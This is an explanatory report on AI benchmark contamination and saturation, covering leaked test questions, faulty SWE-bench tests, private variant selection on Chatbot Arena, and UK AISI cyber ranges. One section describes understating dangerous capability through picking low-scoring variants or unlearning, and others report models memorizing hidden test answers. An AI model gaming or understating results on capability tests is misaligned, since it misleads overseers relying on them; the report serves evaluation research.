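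The last method is to check whether scores fall on a new test of the same style and difficulty. It works on any model and can reveal the effects of training on paraphrased questions or synthetic data. But scores can also fall because developers targeted the original test or because the new questions are harder. A strong model's score may not fall even if it trained on the whole test, because it can solve the new questions anyway.

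### Fresh tests in mathematics

The best-known fresh test is GSM1k, which *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced as a match for GSM8K. Scale AI paid people to write new problems without help from language models, and kept 1,205 of the problems. People could barely tell the new problems from the old. When shown four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, and guessing would have given 20%. The new problems were also about as hard, since another group solved an average of 4.4 of them in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones.

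The models with the largest drops scored about 8% lower on the new problems in GSM1k. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's consistently scored lower, while the scores of the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models barely changed. Even the models whose scores fell could still solve many of the new problems. Phi-2 scored 6% lower but solved more than half of them.

Leaked questions explain only part of these drops. Models that assigned a high probability to the text of GSM8K tended to drop further, but this accounted for only about a third of the variation between models. Oren and colleagues found no sign that Mistral-7B had trained on the GSM8K file. That is compatible with a drop on GSM1k, because training on paraphrases or imitations of the questions could cause one without leaving any trace of their order in the file.

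Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not fall. Mistral is unlikely to have filtered the training data for its largest model alone, so the researchers think strong models learn to solve such problems even if they have also seen the answers.

Cheng and colleagues ran the best comparable experiment on more recent models and published their latest results in November 2026. They tested 16 models, mostly from late 2025, on variants that keep a problem's calculation but change its numbers, names or language. Besides GSM8K, they used the AIME, a contest for American high-school students, and Beyond-AIME, a harder set that fewer developers use. Experts solved all 220 of the harder variants and found no errors.

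| Problems | Average score on originals | Average score on variants | Models that fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.85% | 95.20% | 1 of 16 |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.34% | 57.30% | 10 of 16 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.21% | 72.13% | 16 of 16 |
| AIME 2024 | 84.46% | 70.25% | 16 of 16 |

This time the leading models' scores fell too. On AIME 2024, Gemini 3 Pro scored 94.0% on the original problems and 81.3% on the variants, and GPT-5.1 fell from 92.0% to 75.3%. The drops varied more between models on AIME 2025, where GPT-5.1 went from 88.7% to 88.3%, while the Chinese model GLM-4.6 fell from 92.0% to 76.3%.

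Cheng and colleagues attribute the drops to familiarity with particular problems. Scores clearly fell only on the problems that were both hard and famous, and they fell twice as far on the older set. They did not clearly fall on GSM8K, which is famous but easy, or on Beyond-AIME, which is hard but little known.

That pattern is persuasive, but it comes from only 30 original problems a year. The researchers' range for the average drop on AIME 2024, 11.4 to 17.0 points, reflects differences between models but not between problems. If new numbers made four of the 30 problems too hard for every model, scores could fall by 13 points. This is plausible because contest writers often choose numbers that allow a neat solution. In two failures the researchers describe, the model used a shortcut that worked only for the original problem. Scores dropped by similar amounts when Gemini or Claude wrote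 the variants, but those variants also changed the contest writers' numbers. The effect of contamination on these models is therefore probably smaller than 14 points.

### Newer models and coding agents

DeepSWE, a coding benchmark from the company Datacurve, has 113 tasks that Epoch AI describes as written from scratch, which limits contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compared scores on 89 of them with scores on altered versions from another benchmark, MaxxBench. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weight model, fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The paper treats these drops as a sign of targeting, but the altered tasks may simply be harder, and the comparison had no control like Beyond-AIME to rule that out.

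There is more direct evidence that Kimi K3.1 Pro was trained on Terminal-Bench, whose tasks an agent completes by typing commands. One task asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. When researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it gave the exact vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, which do not appear in the task. A model might guess such ranges from a music textbook, but Kimi K3.1 Pro also mentioned apparent hidden rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. In a separate audit, researchers edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, and the model kept following the old rule.

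The evidence on leading American models is more mixed. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) hid parts of test questions and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to fill them in. All three did much better on established benchmarks than on new ones, which suggests they had seen some of the older questions. But this may not have raised their scores much. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on rewritten questions from CharXiv, a test on scientific charts, the model scored 85.1%, up from 83.2% on the original questions, according to *Section 6*, a set of online notes on the model's system card. Anthropic also found many images from another test, MMMU-Pro, in the model's training data. It could not write equally difficult replacements and left that test's results out of the card.

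### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to fix problems with SWE-bench, which came out in 2023. Each problem includes a description of a bug in one of 12 Python projects and the code as it was before the fix. The model must correct the code without seeing the tests. Some tests check that the bug is gone, and others check that everything else still works. Engineers hired by OpenAI reviewed 1,699 of the original problems, with three engineers on each, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed sound.

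The new version quickly became the standard test for coding models. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the test, and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether models failed the remaining problems because of their own limits or because the problems were faulty.

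Its engineers audited 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. For example, one set of tests looks for a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentions, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In 26 others, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The remaining seven had miscellaneous faults.

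In a separate check for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns. All three recalled details of some official fixes. When given only a problem's identification number, Gemini reproduced parts of the description and the fix, including line numbers.

OpenAI gave examples but no count, and later researchers have measured how common this is. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), experts revealed each bug description piece by piece and asked models what they remembered. Every model recalled details of the fix or its tests for more than 18% of the problems. The paper reports some evidence of leakage for more than 65%, but this includes cases where the model only named the right file or outlined the repair, which a good programmer might sometimes infer from the description.

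#### Separating the faults from the leaks

Faulty tests can explain most of the slowdown in scores. If all 82 faulty problems were impossible, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, not far above the best score at the time.

Contamination helps explain how models passed some problems that should have been nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 such problems. In one, the tests require a setting called "edit_only" that the description does not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had memorized the setting from a later version of the software. If memorization accounts for all 31 successes, it added 6.2 points to GPT-5.2's score. It may also have helped on valid problems, though the model could have solved some of those without it.

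*BenchChecker* (2026) gives a somewhat higher estimate. Excluding the problems it classified as contaminated lowered the scores of the top ten systems by up to 11.8%, which would take a score of 75% down to about 66%. The drop was more than 20% on bugs that take a person one to four hours to fix and less than 10% on quicker ones, so memorization seems to matter most on hard problems. But the excluded problems may have been easier than others in the same group, which would make the estimate too high.

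The original SWE-bench paper found no link between a bug's age and its difficulty for models. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) cites this finding to argue that contamination matters little on SWE-bench. The finding was reasonable evidence about the models of 2023, but it is weak evidence about recent models, which could have been trained on the fixes for all the bugs, old and new.

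Claude Mythos Preview later scored 93.9%, so it must have passed about 50 of the 82 faulty problems. This suggests memorization, but according to the online notes, the scores barely changed when Anthropic removed problems on which any of the models seemed to have memorized the fix, however strict it made the filter. The filter may have missed some memorized answers. The model may also have become good at guessing what a project's programmers would name a function.

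Some of the tests are also too lenient. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for 251 of the 500 problems to catch plausible but wrong fixes, and the scores of the five best agents fell by an average of 14.56 points. That drop is larger than either estimate of the effect of contamination, so a leaderboard could be badly wrong even if no answers had leaked.

Many researchers still use the benchmark. *TestJack* (2026) called it the "de facto standard" for coding agents in October, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels it "Flawed". *SWE Atlas* (2026) notes that Anthropic still reports scores but leaves out problems that show signs of memorization.

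### Canary strings

Some benchmark makers put a canary string in every test file. This is a long random sequence of characters that should appear nowhere else on the web. Developers can remove any document that contains the string before training. A model that can complete the string has probably trained on one of the files. OpenAI recommends "strict adherence to canary strings" when filtering training data, and password protection for test files posted online.

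A filter that searches for the canary string misses every copy of the test that lacks it. Someone who pastes ten questions into a forum post, or converts the files to another format, can easily leave the string out. Canary strings would have protected SWE-bench even less, because the fixes were already in ordinary software projects before the benchmark existed. The filter also depends on the developer's good faith, since a company that wanted the test questions could use the string to find them.

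Removing most of the copies still helps. Suppose a developer collects 40 copies of a test file, 36 of which contain the string. Filtering out those 36 leaves four, about the number at which Oren and colleagues' method began to detect contamination in a small model. They also cite earlier work in which a single copy barely affected benchmark scores. But large models memorize more readily, so a few remaining copies may matter more for them.

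### How much of the decline contamination explains

Contamination seems to speed up saturation more often than it causes it. Models average 95% on new variants of GSM8K, so it would be saturated even if none of its questions had leaked. AIME 2024 is a better example of damage from familiarity. The five best scores range from 90.7% to 94.0% on the original problems and from 75.3% to 81.3% on the variants, so the variants leave more room for later models to improve.

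SWE-bench Pro shows how high scores can go after testers fix the faults and block access to the answers. OpenAI had recommended it as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, partly because no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. The company withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied answers from project histories. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) then repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks and cut off agents' access to the web. The best agent solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks. Some of that score may still come from answers memorized in training, but broken tasks and copied answers can no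 longer explain much of it.

Rough estimates suggest that contamination shortens a benchmark's useful life by months, a substantial loss for one that lasts only a year or two, but that most benchmarks would still have worn out without it. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, or about seven points a month, so the 14 points that Opus 4.8 gained from looking up answers equal two months of progress. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score was rising by only one point a month, so GPT-5.2's 6.2 points of inflation equal about six months. These figures are very approximate because leaks probably inflated the rates of progress too.

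The effect on rankings can be much larger, because developers differ in how well they filter their data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* recalculated the four base models' scores on 20 benchmarks, counting every recited question as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which took it from first place to last, while DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0% to 76.5%. The recalculated score understates ERNIE's ability, since it could surely have solved some of the recited questions without having seen them. But to keep first place, it would have had to solve enough of them to recover about 10 of the 16.6 points it lost.

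## Tuning models to a benchmark without seeing its questions

A developer can keep every test question out of its training data and still publish a score that is too high. It can test many versions of a model and report only the best result, or train the model on the kind of question the benchmark uses. On a dangerous-capability test, the developer may prefer a low score, and similar methods can produce one.

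### The best of 27 tries

Imagine a developer with 27 variants of a model, each of which can answer 80% of the questions in some field. The developer tests each variant on 500 questions. The standard error of each score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018

or 1.8 percentage points, so some variants will score 78% and others 82% by luck. If their luck is independent, the best of the 27 should score about two standard errors above the average, or 83.6%. The extra 3.6 points are pure luck, and the same variant would average 80% on new questions.

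Each further variant adds less to the bias. The best score from 10 variants would be about 2.8 points too high, and the best from 100 about 4.5. Using a longer test reduces the bias much more effectively than testing fewer variants. With 5,000 questions, the best score from 27 variants would be only about 1.1 points too high.

Variants of one model tend to miss the same questions, which also reduces the bias. If three-quarters of the variance in the scores came from questions that were unusually hard or easy for all the variants, the best score would be about 1.8 points too high instead of 3.6.

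Real variants also differ in ability. If their true abilities varied as much as the luck in their scores, the highest-scoring of 27 variants would score about 5 points above the average, and half of that lead would be real. The developer would have picked a better-than-average model but still overstated its ability.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena. They found that Meta was not the only developer to test many variants privately and publish a score only for the one it released. Besides Meta's 27 variants, they counted 10 from Google on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, plus another 16 from Meta on an image leaderboard. They found none from academic laboratories.

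Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and they disclose this. They used Cohere's access to submit two identical copies of its Aya-Vision-8B model without telling the operators that the copies were the same. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the 17-point gap is unremarkable. But a developer could have published the higher score and withdrawn the lower one. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097. That gap is about twice its standard error, so part of it probably reflects a real difference between the versions.

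*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by LMArena, disputes the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had simulated the gain from private testing, but their paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena objected that these figures depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differed. Its own simulation, based on real votes, found a gain of about 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the original simulation did not separate luck from real differences between variants, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

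LMArena's estimate that luck adds 11 points is more believable, and that advantage is small, since a model with an 11-point lead should win about 51.6% of its contests. But the estimate assumes 3,000 votes per variant, and the site's current policy allows a rating after 1,000. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so the same selection would add about 19 points at 1,000 votes, which is more than the gap that contained four models in Cohere's experiment.

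LMArena also argued that the bias disappears as new users vote after a model's release. New votes correct for luck, but not for a developer tuning its model to please Arena voters. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes the Arena's statement that Meta should have made clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". More votes would not have made that model's rating a fair rating of the version Meta offered for download, so the Arena added that version separately. Willison was also disappointed that LMArena's first response to the paper didn't address the paper's point about cherry-picking, since hiding weaker results also hides how well a company's models usually do.

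Developers that test more variants also collect more of the public's questions, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than 30%. Old questions are useful for training because users repeat them, and about 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

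To see how much training on Arena conversations could help, the researchers trained three copies of a small model, with these conversations making up none, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o judging the answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons, respectively. On MMLU, the copy trained without Arena conversations scored 66.5% and the 70% copy scored 65.9%, so the Arena training had not made the model more knowledgeable. LMArena replied that a fixed test with an AI judge is not the Arena. That is a fair objection to the exact figures, but ArenaHard rankings closely match the Arena's, so similar training would probably help there too.

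The operators later changed some of their rules. On September 18, 2025, they began to mark a model's score as "preliminary" if its developer had tested it anonymously before release, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. The label stays until enough people have voted on the released model. If votes from before release still count, an 11-point bias would not halve until the new votes equaled the old ones. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* also requires a developer that wants a score listed before release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model.

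Developers may still test several variants and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked the Arena to publish every score permanently and cap the number of variants, perhaps at three at a time. Without such rules, a reader who sees a high rating can't tell how many variants the developer tried before getting it.

### Practicing the type of question

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt studied what happens when developers train models on the type of question a benchmark uses without showing them the benchmark itself. They do not consider this cheating, because developers have good reasons to teach models to answer questions. But it makes comparisons unfair when some models have had much more of this training than others.

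They tested 56 base models and fitted the equation

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is the computation used in training, c is the point below which models only guess, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023, when developers' reports began to mention this kind of practice, and 0 for older ones. θ is therefore how many points higher newer models score than older ones trained with the same amount of computation. It was about 7 on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

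The researchers then trained all the models further on the same data, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterward, the newer models' advantage was small and statistically insignificant on both benchmarks. Older models improved far more, including some with double-digit gains that had previously scored no better than guessing, which suggests that the newer models had already received similar training.

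Leaked questions could have produced some of the original advantage, so the researchers varied the format of the questions. ARC and HellaSwag, two other benchmarks, usually don't show a model lettered options. Instead, the evaluator calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no clear advantage on either benchmark in this form. When the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's lettered format, newer models scored well above older ones. Removing the lettered options from MMLU eliminated the newer models' lead there. Memorized ARC questions can't easily explain an advantage that appears only in another benchmark's format.

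Giving the models equal practice also changed their rankings, by an average of 4.8 places on MMLU and 7.7 on GSM8K. One model moved 21 places on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent progress since late 2023 for a given amount of computation came from training on the test task.

That conclusion is more convincing for MMLU than for GSM8K. MMLU is meant to test general knowledge, so it should not reward a model for being good with lettered options. But training on 600,000 mathematics problems teaches a model mathematics, which is useful to customers who need calculations. Training all models on the same practice material before testing them shows which ones learn well from it, while their ordinary scores are a better guide to what they can do when they go on sale.

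The correction is also hard to apply to the leading models. The evaluator must retrain each model, pay for the computation, and find enough suitable practice material. Few outsiders can retrain a closed model on hundreds of thousands of examples. The method is more practical for open models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues got similar results on five harder benchmarks, including GPQA, and with 36 models that developers had already trained as assistants.

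### Why repeated testing does less harm than it could

A developer that sees its score after every attempt could in theory do far more than pick the luckiest variant. On a true-or-false test with 500 questions, for example, someone who knows nothing about the subject could submit 500 sheets of random answers and learn only the total score of each. They could then reverse every answer on the sheets that scored below half and take the majority answer to each question across all the sheets. The resulting sheet would score about 79%.

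Because of risks like this, the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that reusing a test set appears to invalidate its statistical guarantees. Yet researchers reused ImageNet's photographs for almost a decade with much less harm than the theory says is possible.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building a new test set of 10,000 photographs. They took the images from the same website and a similar period as the originals, and hired online workers to label them using the original instructions. They also made a new set of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet set than on the original, and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set.

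At first sight, these drops look like proof that researchers had overfitted their models to the old images. But the newest models should then have lost the most, because they came after years of tuning on the same test. They lost slightly less. On ImageNet, the results closely followed the line

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

so a model that had gained 10 points on the old images gained about 11 on the new ones. The rankings barely changed either. The best model on the old test came third on the new one, and AlexNet, a famous model from 2012, was 64th on both. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, the models almost recovered their original scores.

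Kaggle, a site that runs machine-learning competitions, offers a cleaner comparison because its two sets of test data come from the same source, so neither should be harder. Competitors see their scores on one set each time they submit, but the organizers use the other only once, to decide the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the two rankings across 120 competitions and found "little evidence of substantial overfitting". Repeated testing can still do harm, however. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined the automated search for the best training settings and found some overtuning in about 40% of the runs.

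The effect was probably small for several reasons. The test sets were large. If 27 models all had a true accuracy of 80%, the highest score among them on 10,000 images would be only about 0.8 points too high. Models also tend to make the same mistakes, which is the explanation given in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019). And most researchers were trying to build better models, while the trick with random answer sheets works only for someone deliberately exploiting the scores.

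Only part of this reassurance carries over to language models. ImageNet researchers mostly trained their models on the same photographs, while language model developers choose their own training data. We can therefore learn little from the ImageNet and Kaggle studies about training on the test task. Many language benchmarks are also much smaller. If 27 variants of a model each had a true accuracy of 80% and took one year's 30-problem AIME once, with independent luck, the best score would be about 13 points too high.

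Direct tests of language models give mixed results. The leading models of 2024 did about as well on GSM1k, the new version of GSM8K, as on the original, much as we would expect from the ImageNet study. But all 16 models that Cheng and colleagues tested scored lower on altered AIME 2024 problems.

Even the ImageNet result is less reassuring for a dangerous-capability test. A customer who wants the best model needs only a stable ranking, but a rule that depends on whether a model scores above 60% works only if the scores are reliable. Small differences in how Recht and colleagues chose their photographs seem to have moved scores by more than 10 points.

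### When the developer wants a low score

A developer may have to delay a release or pay for stronger safeguards if its model scores high on a dangerous-capability test. Testing several variants and choosing one with a low score can help it avoid this. Suppose a company must add safeguards to any model that scores 60% or more on a 500-question test, and each of its 27 variants would score 62% on average. Each variant has about an 18% chance of scoring below 60%. If the scores are independent, the chance that at least one variant falls below 60% is over 99%.

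*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, warns that companies might one day select results in this way on safety tests, as some already have on ordinary benchmarks. It does not cite a case of this happening on a safety test.

Developers also have honest reasons to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. They can filter the training data, for example by leaving out documents about biological weapons, or use "unlearning", which is further training meant to remove knowledge the model already has. Both methods can make a model safer, but they can also lower its test score more than its ability.

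This can happen when the developer uses a published benchmark to decide what to remove. Suppose a hazardous field has 1,000 important facts, the benchmark covers 100 of them, and a model knows 80% of both the covered and the uncovered facts. If unlearning removes everything the benchmark covers and nothing else, the model will have to guess on the benchmark's four-option questions, and its score will fall to about 25%. But it will still know 720 of the 1,000 facts, or 72% of the field, down from 80%.

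The format of the questions can also mislead testers. WMDP, the best-known published hazard benchmark, uses nearly 4,000 mostly harmless multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' work on MMLU suggests that scores on multiple-choice questions partly reflect skill with the format. Unlearning could lower a model's WMDP score by damaging that skill, without removing much of the dangerous knowledge.

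Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tried to measure how much danger a model's safeguards hide. They multiplied the model's accuracy on WMDP by the share of harmful requests it agreed to answer. For instance, a model that gets 70% of the WMDP questions right but complies with only 10% of harmful requests would score 7%. If it complied with 90% of them once its safeguards were removed, it would score 63%, and the "safety gap" would be 56 points. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of many sizes and found that larger models had larger gaps.

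These results mainly concern models that know the answers but refuse to give them. For unlearning, Dombrowski and colleagues rely on earlier studies, which found that further training can restore abilities that seemed to be gone. A low score after unlearning is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, but the toolkit's results do not show how much usually remains. They also don't cover models trained on filtered data. Filtering should be harder to reverse, because the model never learned the missing material, but it works only if the filter catches much more than the benchmark asks about.

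A tester can look for hidden ability by giving the model some relevant training before the test, much as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did to correct for unequal practice. A large rise in score after very little training suggests that the model already had the ability. With enough training, though, the tester would be teaching the model something new. To check for this, the tester can give the same training to a similar model that never had the knowledge and see whether it improves as quickly.

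Whether hidden ability matters depends partly on who has access to the model. Customers of a closed model have fewer ways to undo its safeguards, so testing it with the safeguards on gives a reasonable first estimate of what they could do with it, though some may get around the safeguards. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, and someone who stole a closed model could retrain it too. Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence in 2025 that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open models with the safeguards removed. McCaslin and colleagues want every report to state which safeguards were active during a test, because results from a fully protected model can understate how dangerous it would be if someone bypassed them.

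## Whether secret or frequently renewed tests last longer

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. They had hypothesized that private ones would last longer, as they should if leaked questions and targeting by developers help shorten a benchmark's useful life. But only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, and they do not name the four.

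### What four private benchmarks can show

Four private benchmarks are too few to reveal even a large effect of secrecy. Of all 60 benchmarks, 29 (48%) had high or very high saturation. If private benchmarks saturate at the same rate, the chance that none of four would be saturated is 0.52⁴, or about 7%. So even if secrecy had kept all four from saturating, the result would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

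Averages on the saturation index, which runs from 0 to 1, don't help much either. Suppose the index has a standard deviation of 0.35 across benchmarks. The standard error of the difference between a group of 56 and a group of four is then

0.35 × √(1/56 + 1/4) ≈ 0.18

so the private benchmarks would have to average about 0.35 lower for the difference to be significant. By comparison, benchmarks more than five years old averaged 0.60 and those less than two years old averaged 0.51, a difference of only 0.09, and age was one of the study's two most consistent predictors. Secrecy could matter three times as much as age without the study detecting it.

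Akhtar and colleagues treat their result as a rejection of the hypothesis, but it leaves the question open. Their advice not to rely on private questions alone is still sound, because secrecy doesn't stop developers from targeting a test or models from mastering it.

Secrecy can still keep leaked questions from inflating a score. Suppose the best score on a hacking test starts at 35% and rises four points a month as models improve, and leaked questions add a constant eight points on the public version. The best score reaches 95% after 15 months on the private version and 13 months on the public one, so secrecy adds only two months to the test's life. But after six months, the best model scores 67% on the public version and 59% on the private one. If a developer must add safeguards at 60%, the public score would require them and the private score would not.

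### Britain's hacking tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has been making harder hacking tests since 2023, and its records show how long partly secret tests can last. According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), AISI first commissioned its own capture-the-flag exercises and later adapted public ones. Players post solutions to the public exercises online, but their finishing times also show testers how hard the exercises are. AISI had to find people to attempt its own exercises so it could time them.

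By the spring of 2026, AISI had 95 exercises at four levels of difficulty, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The security companies Crystal Peak Security and Irregular helped build the advanced ones. Every leading model had been solving all the basic exercises since at least February. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete an expert exercise before April 2025, but a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

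The suite also had too few long exercises. Its longest would take an expert about 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI could still estimate time horizons for the newest models only because it limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Without the limit, models succeeded too often for the calculation to work. The limit kept the suite useful for longer, but the results understated what the models could do.

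Cyber ranges were supposed to be much harder. The first range, called The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding on three of ten attempts. It could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office network that leads to the controls, so its failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. A newer version of the same model later completed Cooling Tower on three of ten attempts and The Last Ones on six of ten.

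#### The range that fell in its first round

AISI then spent five months on Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. Unlike the earlier ranges, it contained no weak path for models to find. A model started with a computer on the network and no password, and had to take over the research department's Windows systems by recovering a scrambled copy of the administrator's password.

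AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on December 1 that both models had solved this cyber range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models beat the new tests the first time AISI ran them, and that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

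The Zero Energy range was easier than AISI had intended. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the main reasons. A mistake in the router's settings let a model reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had also switched off a Windows security feature that worked badly in the simulation, and nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack. The models might have needed longer, or failed more often, on the range as AISI designed it.

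#### What outsiders could have seen

| Test | Material available to outsiders | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Basic exercises | Posted solutions to any exercises taken from public contests | Every leading model solved all of them by February 2026 |
| The Last Ones | A description in an AISI paper | First solved in April 2026, on 3 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | A description in the same paper | Unsolved in April 2026, later solved on 3 of 10 attempts |
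| Zero Energy | AISI's general plans for hardened ranges | Two models solved it in every completed run |

Contamination could have raised scores on the basic exercises, since AISI's early tests included public ones. It is a weaker explanation for the results on The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, because a description of a network is less useful than a copy. Mythos Preview may also have finished training before AISI's paper came out, since AISI called the paper "recent" in April.

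Contamination is very unlikely for Zero Energy. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13 and published its report more than two weeks later. The range had no planted route, so there was no official solution to leak. Even if OpenAI had kept records of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, they would not have contained a successful attack. Records of GPT-6 Astra's runs could in principle have helped GPT-6.2 Astra, but they can't explain how GPT-6 Astra succeeded.

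Targeting is harder to rule out. In April, AISI had announced that it planned to test models on hardened networks with monitoring and software that detects attacks on individual computers. Developers can also get practice networks from SpecterOps, whose *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios and quotes AISI thanking the company for designing and building AISI's earlier ranges. But if practice on other networks taught the models to break into an unfamiliar one, the high scores reflect a real and dangerous skill. AISI also saw the models do things they had not done on its earlier ranges, such as running experiments on the defenses and building their own tools.

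Zero Energy therefore stopped being useful mainly because models had become more capable, and partly because of the faulty router. Nobody ran a public copy of the range alongside the secret one, so this case can't show how much longer secrecy kept the test useful. But it does show that a secret test can be useless for ruling out danger as soon as testers start using it.

### Old questions against unseen ones

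Testers can measure the effect of secrecy more directly by comparing a model's scores on the public and hidden parts of a benchmark that has both, such as ARC-AGI. If the two parts are equally hard, the gap between the scores shows how much exposure has inflated the public score. Testers can make a similar comparison by adding new questions to an old benchmark.

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit software flaws, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Some of the 61-point difference probably comes from memorization, since training data can include descriptions of old flaws. But the new flaws may also be harder to exploit, particularly if defenders now use AI to find and fix the easy ones first.

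Testing an older model could help tell these explanations apart. Suppose a model whose training data ended before anyone disclosed either set of flaws scores 50% on the original test and 25% on the new one. It couldn't have memorized the flaws, so the new test must be harder. If the older model scored about the same on both, exposure would be the more likely cause of GPT-6 Astra's drop.

Other gaps are much smaller. For example, the leading models of 2024 scored about as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K, so keeping GSM8K's questions secret would have done little to delay its saturation.

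### The case for renewing tests

Supporters of renewal would replace questions regularly instead of trying to hide the same ones for years. Their best argument is that the developer of a closed model can keep a copy of every question after one test, which matters much less if the tester plans to replace them. The tester can also publish retired questions so outsiders can check them for mistakes. Renewal, unlike secrecy, also lets the tester make each set harder than the last.

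Akhtar and colleagues recommend renewing benchmarks in several ways, including regular updates, rotating hidden subsets, and questions that people write to defeat current models. They also want a benchmark's makers to decide in advance when they will revise or retire it.

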